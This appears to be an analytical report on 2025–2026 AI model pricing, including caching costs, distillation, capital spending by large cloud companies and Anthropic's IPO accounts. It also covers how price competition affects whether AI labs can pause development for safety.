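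Suppose an agent using Claude Opus 5 starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 50 steps. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens and receives 1,000 tokens of results, such as a test log. In total the model reads 3.45 million tokens, but only 118,000 of them are new. Caching cuts the cost of the job from $18.50 to $3.65.

Changing a word near the beginning of a prompt makes the stored data for everything after it useless, and providers do not keep the data for long. For Opus 5, The Decoder lists a price of $6.25 per million tokens for writing data that is kept for five minutes and $10 for data that is kept for an hour.

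DeepSeek charged $0.0028 per million cached tokens for V4 Flash, 2 per cent of the model's normal input price. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 kept the input and output prices of Fable 5 but cut the cached price by 75 per cent. Woolf writes that cache reads make up 96 to 99 per cent of what coding agents consume, and concludes that Fable became 70 to 75 per cent cheaper to use. The first figure is plausible as a share of tokens, but cached tokens make up a smaller share of the bill because they are so cheap. In the 50-step session, they account for 95 per cent of the tokens and, at Fable 5's prices, 46 per cent of the cost. Fable 5.1 would make that session 34 per cent cheaper. The saving gets closer to Woolf's figure as sessions get longer.

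According to Diario TI's *Anthropic reduce el costo de Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic found that the text processed per request in its coding tool, Claude Code, grew by a factor of 2.6 between March and September, and that model calls per instruction rose by more than 40 per cent. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions it measured or how it chose them. If the figures are right, this growth would cancel much of the savings from cheaper caching. A request with 2.6 times as much cached text, at a price 60 per cent lower, costs 4 per cent more.

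### Small models and short answers

A smaller model needs less compute per token, and distillation can give it some of a larger model's ability. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta trained partly by distillation, needs about a seventeenth as much compute per token as Behemoth. GPT-6.1 Sol may be a recent example. Woolf found it comparable to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the input and output price, less than four weeks after Astra came out. Training on a stronger model's answers could explain this, but so could better data or a better training method.

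Anthropic has tried to stop competitors from distilling its models. With Opus 5.5 it introduced "preserved thinking", which prevents developers from editing earlier parts of a conversation with Claude. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes this makes large-scale copying harder. The restriction applies only to accounts opened since 31 August.

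Developers can also train a model to reach an answer in fewer tokens, or let the customer limit its reasoning. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, customers were worried about their bills, and the company added a setting for low, medium or high effort, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. This setting can affect the cost of a task more than the list price does. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At low effort the drawing cost 0.09 cents and took seven seconds. At maximum effort it cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much, and took more than five minutes.

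### What Claude Opus 5.5 saves

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model costs 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5, although the prices of input and output fell by only 20 per cent. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, explains that Anthropic credits both cheaper tokens and fewer tokens per task. If every token had become 20 per cent cheaper, the calculation would be

0.8 × T = 0.6, so T = 0.75

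where T is the number of tokens that Opus 5.5 uses for a typical task, as a share of what Opus 5 used. The claim would then mean that Opus 5.5 needs 25 per cent fewer tokens.

But the price of cached input fell by 60 per cent, and agents read mostly cached text. This is the 50-step session again, with exactly the same number of tokens for both models:

| | Tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
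| Cache writes | 118,000 | $0.74 | $0.59 |
| Cache reads | 3,332,000 | $1.67 | $0.67 |
| Output | 50,000 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| Total | | $3.65 | $2.26 |

The session becomes 38 per cent cheaper with no reduction in tokens, and a 3 per cent reduction would bring the saving to Anthropic's 40 per cent. The 25 per cent is therefore close to the largest token reduction that the claim implies. The true average depends on how much of a "typical workload" is cached text, and Anthropic's figure could be accurate even if Opus 5.5 used only slightly fewer tokens.

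There is some direct evidence that Opus 5.5 is more economical than Opus 5. In one early test, it audited and repaired a 200,000-line program in under three hours, while Opus 5 took more than 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens, according to Help Net Security. This was only one job, and companies tend to publicise their best early results. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that the 40 per cent saving holds at the default effort setting, but that Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5 at maximum effort.

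### Cost per task

Customers can pay more for a job even when token prices stay the same. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 per cent more per task than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic charged the same price per token for both.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model which uses few tokens must be cheap. In 2025, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Artificial Analysis ran its set of tests on three leading models:

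| | Output tokens used | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 million | $1,498 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92 million | $1,201 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81 million | $859 |

Opus 4.5 used about half as many tokens as the other two, but its higher price per token still made it the most expensive.

Companies also count tokens differently. Willison found that Haiku 5.5's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, turned the same long prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5's did. Anthropic cut the price from $1 to $0.10 per million input tokens, but text that used to count as one million tokens now counts as about 1.25 million, so the real cut is about 87.5 per cent, not 90. For prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, the price is five times as high, and the real cut is about 37.5 per cent instead of 50. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 宣布 10 月 29 日从模型选项中移除 Claude Haiku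 4.5* (2026), roughly 90 per cent of requests to Anthropic's Haiku models had been under that length, but Anthropic puts the average saving at only about 75 per cent because long requests contain more text and so make up a larger share of the bill.

In October the French business site Journal du Net tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in pairs on four tasks: fixing a bug in a well-known piece of software, extracting data from 20 invoices, answering 20 questions about SpaceX's share prospectus and removing duplicates from a customer file. Its report, *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, found that the cost of the same task differed by up to a factor of eight, although two of the three pairs had identical list prices. The testers averaged three runs and set every model to "high" effort, but that setting may not mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies. The results show that models with equal token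 prices can cost different amounts to use, but four tasks are too few to say which company is cheaper in general.

### Chinese models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to models from many companies through one account, so its records show which models they choose when switching is easy. Dong-A Ilbo reported that Chinese models received about 48 per cent of requests from 5 to 11 October, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 per cent. DeepSeek led with 24.5 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 18.6, Google with 17.8 and Z.ai with 13.4. Z.ai's requests had more than doubled in a week. According to the newspaper, DeepSeek charged as little as $0.15 per million input tokens, about a thirteenth of GPT-6.1 Sol's price and a twenty-seventh of Opus 5.5's.

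These shares measure requests rather than spending. Subtracting OpenAI and Google from the three American companies' total leaves Anthropic with 3.9 per cent of requests. HeadTopics reports that Google overtook Anthropic in daily spending on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026 after Gemini 4 Neon came out. In early October, therefore, Anthropic was still earning more than Google there with less than a quarter as many requests. A developer may send thousands of routine requests to DeepSeek and one difficult job to Claude, in which case OpenRouter's ranking would greatly overstate DeepSeek's importance to the developer's budget.

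OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or through a cloud provider, and most individuals use an app such as ChatGPT. Lisk (2026), a paper from New York University's business school, has to assume a size for the rest of the market. Kedrosky (2026), in the investor's newsletter *Chart of the Day*, notes that developers and early adopters dominate OpenRouter. Such users switch more readily than a bank or hospital that has to approve each supplier. Woolf calls OpenRouter the place to go for open-weight models. Many of the leading ones are Chinese, so this would inflate the Chinese share.

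Lisk's results also suggest that fewer customers are moving from American to Chinese models than the shares imply. The study divided OpenRouter's products into open and proprietary models and estimated how use shifts when one product's price changes. When one product's price rose 1 per cent, use of another product in the same group rose by about 0.13 per cent on average, and users switched much less between the groups. A cheaper DeepSeek model would therefore take more business from Alibaba's open models than from Claude. The data cover 27 weeks that ended before the September price cuts, and the pattern could change if the price gap widened or the quality gap narrowed.

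### Efficiency and margin

A seller can cut prices by using less compute per token or by accepting a smaller profit. Developers have made their strongest efficiency claims when releasing new models. Woolf quotes Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5". *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited better inference and caching for its September prices. Neither company has published the compute it uses per token, so outsiders cannot verify these statements.

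DeepSeek's claims are easier to check. Mills writes that technical changes in V4.1 Flash let the company charge less. The model is open-weight, so other companies can run it and see what it costs them. If DeepSeek were selling far below cost, independent hosts could not match its price for long.

Promotions are the clearest cases of price cuts that reduced margins, because a real saving in compute would not expire. Alibaba's half-price offer was tied to a shopping festival, and OpenAI's August price for GPT-5.6 Sol was due to last three months. Anthropic's launch price for Sonnet 5 was also meant to be temporary, but the company made it permanent on 10 August, eleven days after OpenAI cut Luna's price. That decision looks more like a response to competition than a result of finding that the model was cheaper to run.

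Large cuts to an existing model are harder to classify. Xiaomi and OpenAI lowered the price of models already on sale by 99 and 80 per cent. Engineers can make an existing service cheaper to run, as OpenAI claimed to have done with ChatGPT by early 2023, but the old price may also have been far above cost. In the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's calculation, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. The table shows what would happen to a company in that position if it cut all its prices without becoming any more efficient or gaining any customers:

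| Price cut | Revenue | Serving cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $0.15 | 85% |
| 40 per cent | $0.60 | $0.15 | 75% |
| 80 per cent | $0.20 | $0.15 | 25% |

Such a company could cut its prices by 40 per cent and still have a higher margin than most businesses. Even after an 80 per cent cut, it would be selling above the cost of serving, though partner fees and research would have to come out of what remained. OpenAI's margin on Luna may have been much lower, but the example shows that a large price cut is not proof of a large technical advance.

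List prices don't reflect all of the cuts. Companies were offering discounts to corporate clients, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*, which relays an interview with the chief economist of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* noted that Anthropic raised the usage limits on its subscriptions when it released Opus 5.5, so subscribers got more work for the same monthly fee. Records of what customers paid avoid this problem. Woolf cites data from Vercel, another company that passes developers' requests to different models, in which the average cost per token had fallen to 43 per cent of its April level by October. Part of that fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from price cuts.

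## What happened to investment in 2025 and 2026

The prediction that cheap models would reduce spending has failed so far, at least for the companies that buy most of the chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $250 billion on capital expenditure in 2024. The Financial Times put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion, and by October 2026 they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year. Nadella and Amodei had both expected spending to rise, but for different reasons, and the total does not show whether either reason was right.

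### Capital expenditure at the four largest buyers

The 2024 figure is derived from a calculation in *Follow the CAPEX* by Fitzgerald (2026), a commentator who tracks the companies' accounts. He calculated that they spent just over $210 billion between July and September 2026, or 84 per cent of their spending in the whole of 2024. The table gives each company's 2026 figures in billions of dollars. The plans are from Fitzgerald, the nine-month spending from *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish financial news report, and the cash flow from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

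| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent, January–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 175.7 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 132.0 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | 106.0 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 83.1 | −2.1 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 | 496.7 | −26.1 |

Fitzgerald's own total for the nine months is higher, at more than $515 billion, apparently because he includes equipment the companies pay for through long leases. The four companies spent $257.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, so even by the lower total their spending almost doubled in a year. Amazon's plan for 2026 is more than twice the roughly $100 billion it announced for 2025 in the weeks after R1.

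The price war of 2026 had little visible effect on these plans. Between July and October, the combined plan moved from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity it had ordered, which suggests a supply shortage rather than weaker demand. Amazon kept its plan at $220 billion, which leaves $44 billion for the fourth quarter after $75.8 billion in the third, so it will either cut spending sharply or exceed its plan.

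Meta told investors that its Muse models take a great deal of compute to run and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It expects the savings to make Muse profitable once revenue grows, and did not present them as a reason to build fewer data centres.

For 2027, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected its spending to "increase significantly", but neither gave a number. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion, $163 billion more than the cash they bring in, and a Goldman Sachs forecast that the companies' debt will grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

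Banks earn fees by arranging the bonds and share sales that pay for data centres, and Goldman Sachs was one of the two lead banks for Anthropic's stock market listing, so their forecasts are useful mainly for showing what they are telling clients. SpaceX's plan is firmer because the company has to carry it out itself. Finance.ua reported that SpaceX budgeted $88.1 billion for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027, mostly for its Colossus data centres in Tennessee.

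### How the four companies paid

In early 2025 the largest buyers could still pay for their plans mostly out of profits, but by autumn 2026 most of them no longer could. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they spent on property and equipment. In the same period of 2026, the difference was $1.3 billion. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

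They also turned to outside investors. LaC News24 reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta planned to raise $95 billion with support from its chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

Customer demand also grew. Google's cloud revenue rose 103 per cent in a year to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's rose 39 per cent to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). But part of this revenue comes from AI laboratories that use their investors' money to rent chips, including for training models. Anthropic alone has promised Google's cloud business about $121 billion.

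### Anthropic's accounts

Cloud companies' spending also covers office software, search and social networks. Anthropic sells little except AI models, so its accounts are a better guide to what a frontier laboratory does when prices fall. Anthropic made them public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter.

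In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Its revenue grew much faster, so this spending fell as a share of revenue from about 200 per cent to 55 per cent. The quarterly compute figures in the table are approximate because they combine the half-year totals with Tom's Hardware's figure of $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute for the second quarter and the nine-month growth rate in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

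| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.3 billion | 200% |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.0 billion | 148% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.8 billion | 58% |

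The share fell for more than a year and then rose in the third quarter. In the spring, Anthropic's revenue surged on capacity it had ordered long before. In the summer, the company ran short and rented more at short notice, spending $5 billion, or about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

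Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the one before. It attributed the loss partly to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. More expensive compute also reduced its margin, but without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion in compute costs on training, research and its own use of Claude, compared with at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025. This spending grew about fivefold, while the cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold. Amodei had predicted that laboratories would put their savings into better models, and his company's accounts fit that prediction.

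They fit it only loosely, though. The $5.93 billion includes employees' use of Claude, which may be large, since Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. The accounts also don't give the cost of final training runs, so a fivefold rise could include much more experimentation and only slightly larger runs. Spending on compute for research and internal use rose in dollars but fell from at least 103 per cent of revenue to about 36 per cent, which gives some support both to people who expected spending to rise and to people who expected efficiency to relieve the burden.

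OpenAI is probably still spending more than Anthropic. It plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI, while Anthropic will have spent about $29 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third. The figures are not fully comparable, since OpenAI's is a plan and Anthropic's is an accounting expense, but both companies are spending far more than a year earlier.

### Why totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

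Anthropic has also promised to buy compute for many years ahead. Totals for these promises published between September and November 2026 ranged from $518 billion to $895 billion.

| Total | Who published it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026) | Cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the prospectus as first reported |
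| Over $600 billion | The Wall Street Journal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) | Commitments in a confidential draft, without $150 billion still under negotiation |
| $637 billion | Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) | Contracts with seven named suppliers |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | The same contracts, plus estimates for AMD's chips and for Google's chips delivered from 2028 to 2031 |
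| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, in the November amendment | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute |

Part of the rise is real, because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. It then added about $245 billion in new minimum commitments and leases.

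The rest of the difference comes from what each total includes. Some contracts set a minimum payment, others set a maximum, and a few depend on how much capacity the supplier delivers. About $161 billion of the total is rent for Google's chips under leases with Broadcom, which a count of cloud contracts would miss. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic's own figure leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, which would bring the sum to more than $1 trillion.

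Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI shows how much the method of counting matters. Anthropic may pay up to $120.5 billion under it by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity in December 2026. But from early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left as soon as it could, it would pay about $22 billion from December onwards. Counting the contract's maximum instead of only the unavoidable payments would therefore add almost $100 billion for this contract alone.

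Of Anthropic's $518 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, according to the amended prospectus cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some commitments run until 2045, so Free Press Journal's report that Anthropic would spend the full amount in the coming year cannot be right. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. It can probably meet the first year's payments if revenue holds up, but later payments depend on growth that has not happened yet.

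Anthropic's contracts would also limit its response to another sudden fall in training costs. If a rival found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, Anthropic would still owe Amazon, Google and Broadcom for chips through the early 2030s. It would have strong reason to use those chips, either to train a larger model or to serve more customers at lower prices.

### How use responded to lower prices

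Cheaper tokens raise total spending only if the price elasticity is above 1. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, estimated that the short-run price elasticity of customers' use of language models was only just above 1, and concluded that there was limited scope for the Jevons paradox. If the elasticity were 1.1, halving the price would raise use by 114 per cent and spending by only 7 per cent.

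This estimate reflects the short-run response. A company can send more requests to a model within a month of a price cut, but it needs longer to redesign a product around agents. The response could be larger over several years, as in Zhang and Zhang's simulation, but nobody has yet measured that slower effect.

Two sources told Reuters in October that OpenAI was seeking commitments from investors. One of them said the company had told investors that lower prices for its cheaper models had increased use and that further cuts were possible, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A company raising money has an interest in presenting its price cuts as a success, and increased use alone does not show that spending rose.

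According to Anthropic's prospectus, price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.56 billion, so the cuts and discounts lowered the average price by about 3.4 per cent. Customers' purchases, valued at the old prices, grew by 52 per cent.

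Lower prices cannot have caused most of the 52 per cent growth in use. A 3.4 per cent price cut would have that effect only if the price elasticity of demand were about 12, far above any published estimate. Most of the extra use must have come from new customers, new capabilities, more capacity or the general spread of AI agents. The quarter also ended too early to test the effect of the price war, because Anthropic's main cuts came in September. Results for the last quarter of 2026 should show much more of it.

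Anthropic's shortage of compute makes its figures even harder to interpret. A seller short of compute could cut its price and see little extra use because it lacks the chips to serve new requests. When capacity arrives, use may jump even if the price stays the same. An estimate of how price affects use over such a period would partly measure chip deliveries.

Some demand for Claude may also come from competitors who pay for it and train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's amended prospectus does not disclose how much revenue comes from distillation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic is trying to stop the practice, and would lose some sales at first if it succeeded.

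### The market falls of October and November

During the autumn, investors became much less comfortable with the spending. On Thursday 29 October the four big buyers lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. Business Standard reported that Alphabet fell 13 per cent, Amazon 7 per cent and Meta 6 per cent. Shares hardly moved in Microsoft, the only one of the four whose operations still brought in more cash than it invested.

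Cash flow does not explain everything, because Alphabet fell the furthest even though Amazon's cash flow was much worse. AI was also damaging Alphabet's search business, which helped pay for its data centres. Growth in search and related revenue slowed from 17 per cent to 12 per cent in one quarter, as people read AI-generated answers and clicked on fewer links.

Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, lost more than 30 per cent in October as investors worried about debt and the cost of expansion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, dropped 6.4 per cent. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) also lists the removal of Nvidia's chief executive as a cause for concern.

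In January 2025, suppliers' shares fell most, apparently because investors feared that AI companies would buy less. In October 2026, shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell because investors thought the companies were buying too much, or could not be sure of earning the money back. No low-cost model appears in the published explanations of the October fall. The price war could still have contributed indirectly, since falling token prices make it harder to predict what a data centre will earn, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

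Investors' doubts also affected Anthropic's listing. In early October, likely buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after it briefed them on its finances, and some mentioned $1.1 trillion after the market fall of 5 November, The Paypers reported. Anthropic's slowing growth may have mattered as much as the market, as its revenue had grown 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to complaints about some of its models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

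Demand was nevertheless strong when the shares went on sale. Anthropic priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and increased the number it planned to sell. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock market listing on record. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index was still more than 11 per cent lower than in early October.

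AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC privately bought a further $26 billion of Anthropic shares. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, and Anthropic will spend much of the money on what they sell, so their investment is weaker evidence of confidence in AI models than a pension fund's would be.

Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share of the new money adds about $105 billion before fees. The total is more than three times what its contracts require it to pay in the next 12 months. Even if a lower-priced rival sharply reduced Anthropic's revenue in 2027, the company would not have to cut its research immediately, though investors might demand it.

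### Developers with less money

MiniMax and Z.ai do not have that protection. Before the price cuts of 2026, MiniMax was already spending about six times its revenue and Z.ai almost twelve times, according to the accounts for part of 2025 that they published when they went public. When MiniMax halved the price of its M3 models in June, it had to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue and pay for the chips to produce them.

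Keeping up with the frontier also became more expensive. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute, while Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for research and its own use. To keep the same ratio to Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, Z.ai would have needed to spend about $900 million. Better methods make up some of the difference, but a company with half-year revenue of $27 million could raise that much only from investors.

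A low-cost release can reduce research spending at some companies even while the industry total rises. Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI stopped training very large models in a year when the biggest companies were spending more than ever, and its decision isn't visible in the industry total. Such cuts matter for competition because the companies behind the leaders are the most likely to produce the next low-cost release.

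### Why the totals do not show the cause

Suppose a laboratory would have raised its yearly spending from $10 billion to $20 billion as its revenue grew, but spent $3 billion less because a rival released a cheap model. Its spending would still have risen 70 per cent, to $17 billion, so a comparison of the two years would not reveal that the cheap model had reduced it. Spending could also fall for other reasons in a year when a cheap model had increased it.

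Several other things changed at the same time as the low-cost releases, most importantly revenue. Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 were 14 times those of a year earlier, and a company growing that fast would have bought far more compute whatever DeepSeek did. Cheaper models may have brought in some of those customers, but Anthropic's third-quarter figures suggest that price was a minor factor.

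Shortages affected spending too. According to the draft prospectus described by the Wall Street Journal, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were unwilling to sell Anthropic all the capacity it wanted, so it bought from other suppliers at higher prices. When compute prices rise, a company spends more for the same amount of computing. Late deliveries, by contrast, lowered Microsoft's spending for 2026 and will probably add to its spending for 2027.

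Investors' willingness to lend also changed. The big buyers needed to sell bonds and shares to keep up their plans in 2026, so higher interest rates or another fall in share prices could force them to spend less even if demand for AI kept growing. OpenAI interrupted some of its model training in the summer and autumn for safety reasons, which would reduce its research compute for a time even if rivals' prices stayed the same.

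Capital expenditure is also a poor measure of spending on frontier training. Alphabet spends some of its capital budget on chips it hopes to sell, and about 35 per cent of its technical spending in the third quarter went to data centres, which last from seven to 40 years. Those data centres may be used for small, cheap models or large, expensive ones, or for neither.

### Comparisons that would say more

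New contracts would be a better test than annual spending, which mostly reflects orders from earlier years. If low-cost releases reduce investment, companies should sign for less capacity in the months after one than they otherwise would have. Anthropic signed about $245 billion in minimum commitments and leases after June, during the price war, which suggests the opposite. But it was also growing quickly and short of compute, so its case cannot separate the effect of the price war from that of its own growth.

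Comparing companies would better show how a low-cost release affects investment. A cheap coding model threatens a laboratory that earns most of its money from coding tools much more than it threatens Meta, which sells advertising. If both had been increasing their research compute at similar rates before the release, a later difference between them would be better evidence of its effect. Researchers would need each company's quarterly spending on final training runs, experiments and inference. Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to providing this, but outsiders still have to estimate the split.

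Sellers could measure the response to price more directly by offering a discount to a random half of their customers for several months and comparing how much each half spends in total, including with competitors. Records from a service such as OpenRouter would help measure spending with competitors.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI offers a more immediate test of whether cheaper methods reduce a developer's need for chips. From early 2027, Anthropic can give up this compute, one of its most expensive sources, at short notice. Even if it did so soon after a rival's cheap release, it might still use more compute than before, because it has said it wants to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity of its own as that becomes available.

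## Whether a lab can slow down while cheaper rivals follow

A laboratory that delays a model to make it safer gives its rivals time to catch up. The formula for a follower's lag gives a rough idea of how much time a leader can afford. Suppose the leader makes no progress for two months while a follower keeps increasing its compute at 5x a year:

| Follower's compute | Yearly fall in compute needed to match a model | Lead before the pause | Lead after the pause |
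|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 3x | 3.1 months | 1.1 months |
| Half the leader's | 30x | 1.7 months | None |
| A tenth of the leader's | 3x | 10.2 months | 8.2 months |
| A tenth of the leader's | 30x | 5.5 months | 3.5 months |

A lab that pauses loses the most ground to a rival with similar compute, as Anthropic would to OpenAI. A follower with a tenth of the compute threatens the leader's prices more than its lead. The table probably also exaggerates how fast followers would close the last part of the gap, because they learn from the leader's models and publications and would have less to copy if the leader released nothing.

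### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards the company would need before building or releasing more dangerous models, and the company promised to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

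Under this condition, a pause is less likely when rivals catch up faster. Ho and colleagues found that only about four months separated the ten most capable models, so if a four-month lead isn't "significant", Anthropic will rarely have reason to pause. Anthropic is right that one company's pause does not stop the others, but every lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause.

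Anthropic cited competitors in general, so its explanation doesn't show that low-cost releases caused the change. In the same month, the US Defense Department threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic loosened its limits on military uses of Claude. Those limits were separate from the promise to pause, so the dispute explains the change less well than Anthropic's own reason does.

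On 4 June, three days after confidentially submitting its draft prospectus, Anthropic published an essay urging the world to preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The option would cover the whole industry, whereas Anthropic's old policy had bound only Anthropic.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A six-month pause would cost much less than 80 per cent of revenue, because many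 customers who moved to the newest model would otherwise have kept paying for the old one.

Cheap rivals make it less certain that a lab can slow down. On Vercel, the developer platform, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers with demanding work had mostly stayed.

Anthropic warned in the public filing that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer safety limits, TechCentral.ie reported. This is the most direct statement in the prospectus that safety can make the company lose ground. Companies list possible harms in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic recognises the conflict, but not how it would resolve it.

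Anthropic also told investors that it had to divide limited funds between compute, staff and safety. The draft didn't include a figure for safety spending, but the company had said that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research compute in a sample week in July. One week of data isn't enough to tell whether the price war reduced that share.

Enforcing its own rules can cost Anthropic revenue too. The company estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its policies or terms. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation. If they are right, Anthropic has a commercial reason to enforce the rules, because blocking these customers would reduce sales now but slow down rivals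 that train their models on Claude's outputs.

### Automating research and slowing down together

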